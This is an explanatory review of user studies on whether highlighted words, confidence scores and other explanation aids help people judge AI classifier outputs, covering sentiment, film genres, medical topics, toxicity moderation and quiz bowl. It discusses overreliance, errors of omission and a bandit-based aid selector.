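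Because the researchers kept only reviews with a clear sentiment, the AI's mistakes may also have been unusually easy to catch. In ordinary use, a classifier probably makes many of its mistakes on mixed or sarcastic reviews, where people are less sure of the sentiment.

### What participants said they did

After the last review, participants described how they had used Marvin's information. The researchers coded 409 of these descriptions, including some from people who had answered the law-school questions. Of the participants who had seen any kind of explanation, 42% mentioned using it.

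Of the participants who mentioned using the highlights, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster. Only 17% said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. One of these participants became more cautious about Marvin's advice after noticing that it sometimes focused on the wrong points.

Fast reading could explain why highlights make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Someone who skims one-sided highlights sees only the evidence for the AI's answer and can miss its errors. When the AI is right, skimming leads them quickly to the right label. Bansal and colleagues did not analyse speed, so this link between skimming and acceptance is untested.

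On both sets of reviews, more participants also said they used the AI's answer as a first guide than as a check on their own judgment. The design encouraged this by showing the answer and highlights before participants had read the review. Bansal and colleagues warn that this can cause anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first information they receive. However, 23% of participants on beer reviews and 30% on book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI.

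About 22% of the descriptions mentioned the confidence score, and roughly a quarter of those gave a cut-off. One participant wrote, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." The average cut-off was 83% for beer reviews and 89% for book reviews, though one was as low as 65%. People mentioned the score about equally often with and without highlights, so the highlights don't seem to have distracted them from it.

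Feedback changed some people's strategy. One participant in the book experiment stopped taking Marvin's advice after it led to two wrong answers. Another participant got several beer reviews wrong on their own and decided to follow Marvin every time. Someone checking reviews at work would rarely find out so quickly whether each decision was right, and might keep a bad strategy for longer.

These descriptions show what people remembered and chose to mention. Someone who glanced at the colours without thinking about them may not have mentioned them.

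### Film genres: highlights that did help

In *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021) got a more encouraging result with a different task. They trained linear classifiers to assign genres to films from Wikipedia plot summaries. Each of their 200 crowd workers read 40 summaries with two or three assigned genres apiece, and judged whether all of a film's genres were correct.

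Each participant used four versions of the interface, reviewing ten films with each. One version showed only the assigned genres, and the others added confidence scores, highlights, or both. The highlights covered whole sentences. The researchers ran the classifier on each sentence separately and coloured those it scored above 50% for the genre, using stronger colours for higher scores. Participants clicked on a genre to see its highlighted sentences and could turn the highlights off.

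In every group of ten films, five had at least one wrong genre, though participants didn't know this. Because exactly half the cases were wrong, readers can use the published figures to calculate the share of wrong assignments that participants accepted.

| What the interface added | Right assignments accepted (r) | Wrong assignments accepted (w) | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% | 66% | 57.7% | 0.5 |
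| Confidence scores | 82% | 67% | 57.7% | 0.5 |
| Highlighted sentences | 80% | 59% | 60.4% | 0.6 |
| Both | 83% | 59% | 62.2% | 0.7 |

Adding highlights to the confidence scores significantly raised accuracy, by 4.5 points. Unlike the highlights on beer reviews, these led people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. The gain would therefore not depend on the AI's accuracy, provided people kept behaving the same way. Highlights without confidence scores did not significantly improve accuracy.

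This result is also based on many more AI errors. In the experiment, 1,000 of the 2,000 films had a wrong genre, whereas each set of reviews had eight mistakes, so a few unusual films could not have produced the difference.

Even with both kinds of help, people accepted 59% of the wrong assignments. Qu and colleagues put the figure at about 40% in their conclusion, but that matches the share of accepted assignments that were wrong. The AI was right 50% of the time by design, so an accuracy of 62.2% is better than the AI's but not high.

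Highlights may have helped here because the classifiers processed words without their context, which sometimes made their mistakes easy to see. One film was wrongly classified as "Crime", and its most strongly highlighted sentence described the character as an insurance agent. The word "agent" probably caused the error, and a reader who saw the whole sentence could tell why. RoBERTa uses context, so its mistakes on reviews may have been harder to recognise from a few coloured words.

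The task may also have suited highlights better. A film could have two correct genres and one wrong one, and participants could look at the evidence for each genre separately. When they also had confidence scores, they divided their time looking at evidence less evenly among the genres, which suggests that the scores helped them decide what to check. They kept the highlights on for more than 60% of the time. They took about 45 seconds per film with every version of the interface, so the extra accuracy took no extra time. The experiment did not vary these features one by one, so it can't show which of them mattered.

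Qu and colleagues also suggest that highlights help most with difficult genres. For films labelled "Period Piece", accuracy rose from 38% with no help to 52% with both kinds of help. But this was the only one of the 16 genres they tested for which the interface made a significantly different contribution (p < .05). With that many tests, one such result could easily be due to chance.

### Medical topics: more confidence, little change in accuracy

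Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) gave 30 people with graduate-level training a harder task in a later laboratory study, *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*. Participants read the titles and abstracts of medical papers and judged whether each paper belonged to a topic that a linear classifier had assigned to it, such as "mortality" or "surgery". They judged 12 papers with no help and 12 with both confidence scores and highlighted sentences. Half of the assignments were wrong.

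Accuracy was 60.0% without help and 63.1% with it, which was not a significant difference. The published figures imply that, with help, people accepted more of the right assignments (72%, up from 68%) and fewer of the wrong ones (46%, down from 48%). But with only 360 decisions for each version of the interface, the study could easily have missed a gain as large as the one for film genres. It also had no version with confidence scores alone, so it could not isolate the effect of highlights.

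The help had a clearer effect on how people felt than on their accuracy. On a seven-point scale, their average confidence in their judgments rose from 3.7 to 5.2, and their rating of how well they understood the system's predictions from 3.3 to 5.3. They also took longer, 120 seconds per paper instead of 105. People who feel much surer but are hardly more accurate may be less likely to ask a colleague about a doubtful case.

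In interviews afterwards, 25 of the 30 medical participants said they had used the highlights to question the system's predictions, and 23 said they had used them to double-check their own decisions. The crowd workers reported far less checking for reviews. This may be partly because the medical participants were interviewed about their decisions and had longer, harder texts to judge.

Highlights sometimes helped people see why the system was wrong, for example when a coloured sentence mentioned the topic only as a subject for future research. But others saw relevant words in a highlighted sentence, didn't check the context and accepted a wrong topic. They made the same mistake as the classifier, which counted words and ignored context. Some people read only the highlighted sentences and missed important information elsewhere.

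Participants also misread the highlights and confidence scores. Twelve thought that a stronger colour meant more words related to the topic, although one influential word could be enough to produce it. Some took a confidence score of 50% to mean "somewhat confident", when it meant complete uncertainty. Two rejected correct topics because the score was close to 60%. Others ignored the highlights whenever the score was low, even though the coloured sentences could still have been the most relevant part of the abstract. Qu and colleagues suggest that interfaces should explain what the highlights mean in such cases.

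### Recent experiments

RoBERTa dates from 2019, and language models from 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes on reviews with a clear sentiment. If a model classified 49 of 50 reviews correctly, participants would see only one mistake and have little chance to learn when to doubt the model.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested highlighting and written reasoning on a different task, making decisions about tutoring. People did somewhat better with AI-generated explanations, particularly when they had both kinds, but in most conditions they remained less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time. Novices followed the AI more than experts did, which raised their overall accuracy but also led them to accept more of its wrong answers. Participants took longer with AI assistance.

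*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance without highlights. When an AI's confidence was low, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers. When the AI was right, people's accuracy was 17.4 points higher than without this help. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

Conversation with a language model may work differently. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. They improved even on questions that the AI could not answer correctly by itself. In the review experiments, people who could only accept or overrule a fixed answer did worse on every question the AI got wrong. The questions and models also differed, so it is unclear how much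 of the difference was due to conversation.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI systems, cites the 2021 review experiments as evidence that confidence scores and feature-based explanations do not reliably improve people's judgment of when to trust an AI, and can make overreliance worse. The beer-review results support this for highlights, but the film-genre experiment shows that highlights can sometimes help people reject wrong answers. The review experiments are weak evidence about confidence scores because every group that used the AI saw the scores.

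## What readers overlook when toxic words are highlighted

Bansal and colleagues had little chance to see whether highlights help people catch errors, because each set of reviews contained only eight AI mistakes. Carton and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2020 experiment on toxic comments, where the model was wrong about most of the comments participants saw. Highlights saved time but made no measurable difference to accuracy or to how often people agreed with the model. When people saw highlights without the model's prediction, they underestimated the toxicity of comments more often.

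### How the toxicity experiment worked

The comments came from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss their edits. In an earlier project, at least ten crowd workers had rated each of about 100,000 comments on a five-point scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". Carton and colleagues sorted the comments into four classes by the share of raters who found them toxic: small minority (up to 25%), minority (25% to 50%), majority (50% to 75%) and large majority (over 75%). Participants had to guess the class, so their answers could be marked right or wrong even though toxicity is a matter of opinion.

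The model picks the right class for 86% of ordinary comments, so a random sample would have contained few mistakes. The researchers instead chose 96 comments, half of which the model had misclassified. The comments were in two sets of 48, with a quarter from each class.

The researchers then asked 108 new raters, 54 for each set, how toxic they found the comments, and used their answers as the ground truth. They did this partly because searching for disagreements between a model and its labels also finds comments where the label is wrong and the model is right. Judged by the new ratings, however, the model did even worse, classifying 36 of the 96 comments (37.5%) correctly. Many of the comments were probably close to the line between two classes, where a few raters can decide the label.

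Another 480 crowd workers made the predictions in August 2018, with 80 in each of six groups. Each worker judged one set of 48 comments and earned $1.25 plus five cents for every correct answer. Groups that saw the model's prediction were warned in their instructions that it was "not entirely reliable".

| What participants saw | Correct class | Same class as the model | Class too low | Class too high | Seconds per comment |
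|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Full highlights, no prediction | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |
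| Model alone | 37.5% | – | 39.6% | 22.9% | – |

Carton and colleagues divide errors into false negatives and false positives. In each row, the two error rates and the rate of correct answers add up to about 100%, so each is a share of all judgments. False negatives include placing a comment in "majority" when it belonged in "large majority", as well as missing its toxicity completely.

### Accuracy and agreement with the model

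People who saw only the comments chose the same class as the model 43.2% of the time. Showing the model's prediction raised this to 53.5%, or about five more comments out of 48. Adding highlights left it almost unchanged, at 53.3%.

On beer reviews, by contrast, one-sided highlights led people to accept more of the AI's answers than the confidence score alone did. The toxicity highlights may have had two effects that cancelled each other out. People tended to agree less with a prediction that a comment was toxic when they could see the words behind it, but more with a prediction that a comment was harmless, which usually came with no highlights. As Carton and colleagues put it, people were inclined to criticise positive evidence but less inclined to question a lack of evidence.

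Seeing the prediction made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy fell from 54.4% to 52.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With full highlights added, it was 52.4%. The model was wrong on about 30 of every 48 comments, and unaided people were 17 points more accurate, so highlights could not have raised accuracy simply by making people trust the model more.

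The experiment could still have missed a small benefit. Carton and colleagues recruited enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, which implies a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points for the difference in accuracy with and without highlights. A gain as large as the 4.5 points that Qu and colleagues found for film genres therefore looks unlikely, but a gain of two points is still possible.

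The model was also unusually inaccurate. People were warned about its reliability and then saw many wrong predictions, so they may have been more sceptical, and might have looked at the highlights more critically, than they would with a model that is right 86% of the time.

### Errors of omission

Highlights shown without the prediction raised the share of comments that people placed in too low a class from 27.6% to 35.3%, and reduced the share placed in too high a class from 17.9% to 13.3%. Both were statistically significant. Over 48 comments, the changes amount to nearly four more underestimates and about two fewer overestimates.

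Carton and colleagues suggest that people focused on the highlighted text and neglected the rest, which sometimes contained evidence of toxicity. Missing a problem because an aid didn't flag it is called an error of omission, while acting on a false flag is an error of commission. For example, a hypothetical comment might read, "Thank you for your contribution. It is touching to see someone at your level attempt grammar." No single word is an insult, so a model might highlight nothing, and a reader looking for highlights might take the comment to be polite. Highlights suit such comments badly, so *BiasX* (2023) explains the implied bias in writing instead.

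People may also have underestimated how toxic comments were because they doubted the highlighted words. A reader who sees only one swear word in red might decide that most people wouldn't mind it. Doubting the highlighted words and trusting the unhighlighted ones would both lower estimates of toxicity, which would lead to more misses and fewer false alarms. In signal detection theory, this would be a change in response bias rather than an improvement in telling comments apart. The researchers measured people's choices and speed but not what they read, so they couldn't separate the two explanations.

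The evidence is weaker for interfaces that also show the model's prediction. There, full highlights raised underestimates from 31.5% to 33.7% and lowered overestimates from 16.0% to 13.9%, but neither change was significant. Showing the prediction without highlights had already shifted errors in the same direction, though not significantly. This shift may be partly because the model underestimated toxicity more often than it overestimated it.

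Medical studies provide clearer examples of people missing what a computer fails to flag. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when an alert system failed to warn them than when they had no system. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people missed many cancers when the computer's marks on a mammogram were wrong or absent. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) points out that marks laid over an image capture attention, which may make overreliance worse. Highlighted words might have the same effect, though reading a comment is a different task from searching an image.

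How much such errors matter depends on the platform. If missing a threat is worse than removing a harmless joke, highlights that reduce false alarms but increase misses would be a poor choice. Toxic comments are also much rarer in ordinary use. Only about 10% of comments in the original collection had a toxicity score of at least 50%, compared with half of those chosen for the experiment. Moderators would have fewer chances to miss toxicity, but they might also get used to comments without highlights and check them less carefully.

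### Speed and the type of highlight

People took 10.2 seconds per comment without help and 11.9 seconds when they saw the prediction, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. When they also saw full highlights, they took 9.95 seconds. Over 48 comments, the highlights saved about a minute and a half, enough to offset the delay from the prediction.

The study had no attention checks, because they would have encouraged people to read every word and could have hidden any effect on speed. To see whether careless participants had distorted the results, the researchers excluded 22 people with unusually low accuracy. The time saved by highlights was still significant (p = .041), but the delay from the prediction no longer was (p = .067).

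Carton and colleagues suggest that when time doesn't matter, leaving out highlights may sometimes be better because people then have to work through their disagreements with the model. In this study, however, the extra time people spent without highlights didn't visibly improve their accuracy.

Full, partial and keyword highlights did not differ significantly on any measure. A basic list of toxic words may therefore work as well as a neural network for choosing what to highlight. But the comparison was not very sensitive, because about half the comments had little or no highlighting in any version.

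### Finding the words and judging them

Carton and colleagues suspect that highlights failed to improve accuracy because toxic words are easy to find, while predicting how other people will take them is hard. An insult between friends may contain the same words as one between strangers, and highlighting those words doesn't show how many people would object.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) provide some support for this view in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. They analysed HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts that three crowd workers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers also marked the words that justified their labels. On posts where the workers split between "hate speech" and "offensive", the words marked by pairs who chose different labels overlapped by an average of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label.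 Some workers marked exactly the same words and still disagreed about the label.

Only three workers labelled each post, so the researchers could not rule out careless labelling. But someone who misread a post would probably not have marked the same words as someone who read it properly. The workers seem to have agreed on which words were evidence but disagreed about how serious that evidence was, and highlights alone cannot settle that disagreement.

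*HateBuffer* (Park et al., 2025) tested an interface that disguised the targets of hateful comments or softened offensive language to protect moderators' well-being. Average accuracy was 79% in the control group, 75% with disguised targets and 80% with softened language, and the differences were not significant. If people can judge comments about as well when the offensive words are softened, highlighting those words may not help much.

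### Tests with professional moderators

The participants in the 2020 experiment were untrained and saw comments without the surrounding conversations. They also had to guess what other people thought, whereas moderators apply a platform's rules. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues tested highlights with 25 experienced Snapchat moderators in *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024).

Each moderator judged 2,400 posts. A third came with no help, a third with a description of the rule the post had supposedly broken, and a third with tagged highlights, which mark a phrase and name its role. In a post that calls immigrants parasites, for example, one tag marks "immigrants" as the target and another marks the insult as a dehumanising comparison.

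Tagged highlights saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average 18.14 seconds. Over 800 posts, which take about four hours, that saves 18 minutes. The descriptions of rules had no effect on speed. With the tags, nine moderators were significantly faster, 13 showed no clear change and three were slower. The three slower moderators had all seen the tagged posts first, when they may still have been getting used to the material.

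The tags did not significantly change accuracy. Overall accuracy is a weak measure here, because 90% of the posts broke the rules and a moderator could have scored 90% by reporting every post. The other 10% are a better test, because they were harmless posts that the researchers had given misleading tags. The tags did not significantly reduce accuracy on these posts either. If the comparison pooled all of the moderators' roughly 2,000 decisions on such posts for each version, the difference was less than about three percentage points. This suggests that experienced moderators can often recognise when a highlight is wrong.

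The experiment could not show whether highlights make moderators miss harmful posts that the AI classifies as harmless, because every post was presented as a suspected violation. In another 10% of the posts, the researchers replaced a correct tag with a false one. These posts still broke the rules and their remaining tags still suggested a violation, so a moderator who trusted the tags would have made the right decision for the wrong reason.

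The tags were also better than those of any real system at the time. The best published model scored 53% on F1, a measure that combines the share of its tags that are correct with the share of the correct tags it finds. The researchers therefore used tags written by people and added errors by hand. Even so, some moderators criticised the inaccurate tags and said they sometimes still had to read the whole post for context. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the tagged highlights to the other versions, and 60% said they had used them consistently.

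### Other recent tests

Highlights may make judging flagged tweets less upsetting. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked 283 crowd workers to judge 12 tweets that a RoBERTa model had flagged as hateful, half of them wrongly. On a scale combining six five-point ratings, negative feelings rose by 1.7 points among people who saw LIME highlights and by 3.4 points among those who saw no explanation. The researchers report no significant gain in accuracy over no explanation.

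They suggest that highlights may have reduced discomfort by letting people look at a few hateful words without taking in the whole sentence. If so, looking only at those words could also lead people to miss hateful content elsewhere in a post.

A later study, *Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025), found a large gain in accuracy. The researchers recruited 100 people through the crowdwork site Clickworker to decide whether posts were hate speech. Some highlights named the intent behind a phrase, such as a threat or derogation. The researchers used GPT-4o to produce examples of these intent labels, then trained a smaller model on them.

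People were right 79% of the time with intent highlights, 67% without highlights and 66% with highlights on random words. The classifier alone was right 70% of the time, so people with intent highlights did better than either people or the classifier alone. With highlights that marked only mentions of social groups, people were right 68% of the time, which suggests that the improvement came from naming the intent. Naming it may have shown people how a phrase related to the decision, which plain red highlights could not do.

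But a tag such as "threat" nearly gives the answer, so participants may simply have followed the tags. Carvallo and colleagues don't report how often the tags pointed to the right decision, or how people did when the tags were wrong. The researchers also used only posts on which at least four of five senior moderators had agreed, so these were probably clearer than many that moderators see. The result is promising, but it doesn't show that the tags helped people catch AI errors.

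Unlike the Snapchat moderators, these participants were slower with tagged highlights, taking 33 seconds per post instead of 27. Moderators who already know the categories may need less time to understand the tags. Participants took 38 seconds when random highlights replaced the intent tags, so poor highlights can slow people down without improving accuracy.

It is unclear whether these results extend to other kinds of moderation. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of methods for software engineering, found no controlled studies in that field on how marking toxic words affects reviewers' efficiency and decisions. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, ran a larger experiment, with 450 people, on reporting illegal posts, but they tested written arguments instead of highlights.

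Some tools also influence which comments moderators read. Liu, Choi and Chandrasekharan built one that charts toxicity across Reddit discussions and highlights comments that may need attention (*Needling Through the Threads*, 2025). Ten Reddit moderators tried it, and the researchers concluded that it helped them find areas of concern quickly without reading entire discussions. But the researchers note that automatic filters can miss harassment in polite language. A moderator who relies on such a tool might never open a discussion that contains this kind of harassment.

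In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowd workers to decide in advance when to trust a toxicity model by writing keyword rules. They found that explanations helped people write the rules more efficiently. On comments like those the model had learned from, the rules made its toxic predictions more precise. But the system takes no action on comments that match none of the keywords, so a polite insult could pass without anyone checking it.

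## Speed, expertise and the choice of highlights in quiz bowl

Quiz bowl players often answer before they have seen the whole question, because they can lose it by waiting for one more clue, whereas reviewers and moderators can usually read a whole text before they decide. Feng and Boyd-Graber used the game to compare highlights with other aids in 2019, and in 2022 they tested a program that chose which aids each player saw. Highlights seemed to help experts more than any other single aid did. Novices answered sooner with aids, but they trusted the AI's bad guesses too much.

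### How quiz bowl works

A quiz-bowl question gives several clues to a single answer, starting with the most obscure. *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives an example whose first clue is that an opera's librettist played a character whose dying wish includes a glass of wine. The last clue is that Mozart wrote the opera and it is named after an enchanted woodwind instrument. An opera expert could answer "The Magic Flute" after one sentence, while most other people would have to wait for the end.

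Players press a buzzer to interrupt the question and answer. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong interruption loses five, so interrupting gains points on average only if the player is right more than a third of the time. A player who answers wrong can't try again, and the opponent can hear the remaining clues before answering for ten points. Waiting is also risky, because the opponent may answer first.

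For an AI, quiz bowl is text classification with a very long list of labels. *Besting the Quiz Master* (Boyd-Graber, Satinoff and colleagues, 2012) had already treated such games as incremental classification, in which the text arrives piece by piece. Rodriguez and colleagues' system chooses among about 25,000 possible answers and updates its choice as more words appear. Its early choices are usually wrong. On test questions, a version based on BERT was right about 9% of the time after the first sentence and 49% after the whole question. A version that searched old questions for matching words was right 6% and 55% of the time at the same points. Almost 18% of the test questions had answers that never appeared in the training data, so no version could get them right.

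With so many labels, people also need to know the topic to replace a wrong guess with the right answer. Experts often know enough to do this. A novice who knows nothing about the topic can't answer more questions correctly than the AI, but can still score more points by staying silent when the AI's guess looks wrong or by choosing a better moment to answer.

### Which aids helped experts and novices

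The 2019 study used 160 new questions and three aids:

- a list of the AI's ten best guesses with their scores
- highlights on the words in the question that mattered most for the top guess
- evidence, meaning snippets from the old questions or Wikipedia pages that best matched the question

Each aid could be on or off, giving eight combinations, including one with no aids. The interface picked a combination at random for each question, favouring those the player had seen least. Players differ greatly in ability, and this design let Feng and Boyd-Graber compare each player's results with and without an aid.

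After excluding people who answered very few questions, the researchers had 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices. The experts were quiz-bowl enthusiasts who played against each other, often with different aids on their screens. Seven of them answered all 160 questions. The novices were crowd workers who played without opponents, and most stopped after the required 20 questions.

The researchers used a linear model to separate the effect of the aids from other factors. It predicted whether an answer would be correct from the combination of aids, the player, the question and how much of the question had appeared. For experts, it also accounted for the competition. A positive coefficient for an aid means that players were more often right when they had it, other things being equal.

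Among single aids, highlights had the largest coefficient for experts and evidence had the largest for novices. Experts did better still when they saw highlights and evidence together, a combination that also coloured the matching words in the evidence. Novices got no extra benefit from that combination, and seeing guesses and evidence together helped them less than the separate effects would suggest. Feng and Boyd-Graber think novices may have had too much to read. Experts probably knew when they could safely look away from the question and how to judge what they found.

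Part of the difference may have a simpler cause. In the interface's example, the evidence panel is headed "for Congo River", so it reveals the AI's top guess even when the list of guesses is off. Highlights on the question show which words led to the guess but don't name it. A novice who has never heard of the Lualaba River gains little from seeing its name in colour, but can copy "Congo River" from the evidence panel. The study therefore can't separate the value of evidence as an explanation from the value of being told the AI's guess.

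The ranking is also uncertain, especially for novices. Feng and Boyd-Graber report no significance tests for it. The novice model had almost 200 coefficients, most of them for individual questions and players, but only about three answers per coefficient. The expert model had about ten answers per coefficient.

#### Answering earlier

Aids also changed when people answered. Novices waited much longer than experts without aids but answered at about the same point with them, although novices were right less often. Highlights sped up answers the most in both groups. Experts gave more correct answers early in the question without becoming significantly more aggressive overall.

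Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the AI too much, particularly near the start of a question, where its guesses are weakest. Experts seemed better at ignoring bad suggestions. This fits the results for beer reviews, where highlights led people to accept more wrong answers. In quiz bowl, players can also lose points by accepting a guess too soon, because the AI's guess may be wrong after ten words but right after fifty.

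Impatience could explain some of the novices' early answers. They had no opponent to beat, so they lost no points by waiting for the last clue, but answering early let them finish sooner. The researchers required a positive final score, but a player could get one by being right slightly more than a third of the time.

The shift in timing also affects how to read the accuracy results. The linear model compares answers given at the same point in the question. If highlights make a player answer after 40% of the question instead of 60%, the player has fewer clues and a weaker AI guess, and the coefficient for highlights doesn't include the resulting loss of accuracy. An aid can therefore have a positive coefficient even if it doesn't increase the number of questions the player gets right.

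In one example, the question described an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax in protest at the Mexican-American War. The evidence included a passage about Thoreau with "refused", "poll tax" and "Mexican-American War" highlighted. Three experts who saw this evidence correctly answered "Civil Disobedience" before the halfway point of the question. Without it, the earliest correct answer came after 72% of the question.

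The other question was about Copernicus, whose book has a preface titled "Ad Lectorem". The AI guessed correctly, and its evidence included a statement that the preface "was not actually by him". Three experts rejected the guess and gave other answers. The evidence supported Copernicus, but Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that the "not" confused people who had only seconds to read it. The highlights marked the matching words, "Ad Lectorem", "preface" and "book", but couldn't show how the sentence connected them.

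The paper doesn't report how often the AI was right on these 160 questions. Readers therefore can't calculate what share of the AI's right guesses, or of its wrong ones, players accepted, or compare the players' accuracy with the AI's. The study shows that some aids probably helped people more than others, but not that people and the AI together did better than the AI alone. The results of Rodriguez and colleagues can't supply the missing accuracy figure, because they come from other questions and the AI's accuracy depends heavily on when the player interrupts.

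### Scoring early answers

If different aids suit different people, an interface could learn which ones to show each person. Feng and Boyd-Graber built a selector for their 2022 study that learns this from the results. It chooses aids based on the player, the question and the AI's confidence, whereas adaptive highlights depend only on the AI's confidence.

To learn, it needs a score for each answer. Accuracy alone would reward players for waiting until the end, so the researchers used a measure called expected wins. A wrong answer scores nothing. A correct answer scores an estimate of the chance that it would have come before an opponent's:

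expected wins = Σ cᵢ · π(tᵢ).

Here cᵢ is 1 if the player answers question i correctly and 0 otherwise, and tᵢ is the share of the question that has appeared when the player answers. The weight π(t) falls as t rises. Rodriguez and colleagues used records of past games to estimate it as the share of human players who had not answered correctly by point t. A correct answer is worth 0.3 halfway through the question and 0.05 at the end.

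This measure favours early guesses more strongly than the game does. Suppose one player answers ten questions at the halfway point and gets four right, while another waits until the end and gets all ten right. The first player scores 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 expected wins, and the second scores 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. A halfway guess with a one-in-six chance of being right is worth as much as a certain answer at the end, but in the game it would lose 2.5 points on average. A selector that maximises expected wins could therefore learn to show whatever makes people answer early, even if they are often wrong. This would work only up to a point, because the score gives credit only for correct answers.

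### How the selector chooses what to show

The AI's best guess was always on the screen in this study, so differences between the groups can't come from hiding it. The selector controlled five other items:

- Alternatives, the top five guesses with their confidence scores
- Evidence, the four most similar training questions
- Highlights on the question
- Highlights on the evidence
- Autopilot, which coloured the AI's guess red when it recommended answering and grey when it recommended waiting

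Autopilot recommended answering when the top guess's confidence score was more than 0.05 above the runner-up's.

The researchers allowed only five combinations of evidence and the two kinds of highlights, because some, such as highlighting evidence that isn't shown, make no sense. Alternatives and Autopilot could each be on or off with any of these, giving 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 configurations. The selector chose one configuration at the start of each question and kept it until the end, although the highlighted words changed as more clues appeared.

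For each configuration, a model predicted the player's expected wins on the question from a BERT representation of the question and 14 other features. Six described the AI's guesses, such as the confidence gap between the top ones and whether they had kept their rank. Four described the player's record so far: accuracy, when they usually answered, average expected wins, and how far that average fell short of what perfect timing would have earned. The last four measured the highlights, including the share of words coloured and the longest coloured stretch.

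The selector learns only from the configuration it shows. If a player does well with highlights, nobody knows how that player would have done on the same question with evidence instead. If the selector always showed the configuration with the best record, it might never find a better one. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them.

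The selector used a rule called LinUCB, which Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, developed to choose news stories for visitors to a website. For each option a, it calculates

score(a) = xᵀθₐ + α·√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

and picks the option with the highest score. The vector x contains the features, and θₐ contains the weights learned for option a, so the first part is the predicted payoff. The second part is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix Aₐ records the situations in which the rule has already tried option a, and the bonus shrinks as similar cases accumulate. The constant α sets how much the rule explores.

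The calculation is easier to follow if we ignore the features and give every question the same single input, x = 1. For a configuration shown n times, the prediction is its total payoff divided by n + 1, and the bonus is α/√(n + 1). In an invented example, a player has answered 26 questions with three configurations, and α is 0.4.

| Configuration | Times shown | Total expected wins | Prediction | Bonus | Score |
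|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question highlights | 15 | 3.5 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Highlights and evidence | 3 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| No aids | 8 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Question highlights have the best prediction, but the rule shows highlights with evidence because it has tried that combination only three times. If the player then answers wrongly, the combination's prediction falls to 0.12 and its bonus to 0.18, which lowers its score to 0.30, and the rule returns to question highlights. If the player answers correctly at the halfway point, the score rises slightly to 0.36 and the rule shows the combination again.

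With real features, the bonus also depends on the situation. A configuration that the selector has often tried when the AI was confident may still get a large bonus when the AI is unsure. But each player had a personal selector, and 60 questions spread over 20 configurations allow only three tries of each. With so few tries, the selector can learn much only if results with one configuration help predict results with another.

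### What the selector achieved

Feng and Boyd-Graber tested the selector with 20 crowd workers and 20 experts. The crowd workers each answered 60 questions alone. The experts played 144 new questions against each other in a tournament with six rounds of 24. The experts started in one of three rooms based on how they rated their own skill, and after each round the top 20% in a room moved up and the bottom 20% moved down.

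The researchers compared the selector with four alternatives: no aids beyond the AI's guess, all aids all the time, Autopilot alone, and a random configuration for each question. Experts did not get the version without aids, because the researchers had promised an interface with explanations. They also calculated how the AI would have scored by following Autopilot without a person.

Players with the selector had the highest average total of expected wins among everyone who worked with the AI. Experts with the selector also beat the AI playing alone. Crowd workers with the selector roughly matched the AI and did slightly better than crowd workers who saw all the aids. Crowd workers without any aids scored much lower than the AI, even though they could see its guess the whole time.

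The crowd workers' result is unsurprising, since they rarely know the answer themselves. They can benefit from the AI's right answers but can rarely correct its wrong ones. Experts can sometimes replace a wrong guess with a right answer, and Feng and Boyd-Graber say that the AI was about as accurate as the experts.

#### What the samples can support

These comparisons depend on very few people. An even split would put four of the 20 crowd workers in each of the five versions, and five experts in each of the four expert versions. The large number of questions makes each person's score more precise, but one group could still have better players than another. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, the difference between two groups' averages would have to be about 1.7 times the usual spread between players with four people per group, or about 1.5 times with five. The paper shows average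 scores as curves and gives no confidence intervals or significance tests, so the order of the groups could be partly due to chance.

Feng and Boyd-Graber note that the gap between the selector and the version with all aids grew as the game went on, and link this to the selector's growing knowledge of each player. But the curves show cumulative scores, so the gap would grow even with no learning. A group that gains 0.05 more expected wins per question from the start will be ahead by one after 20 questions and by seven after 140. The curves would show learning only if they separated faster in later questions than in earlier ones.

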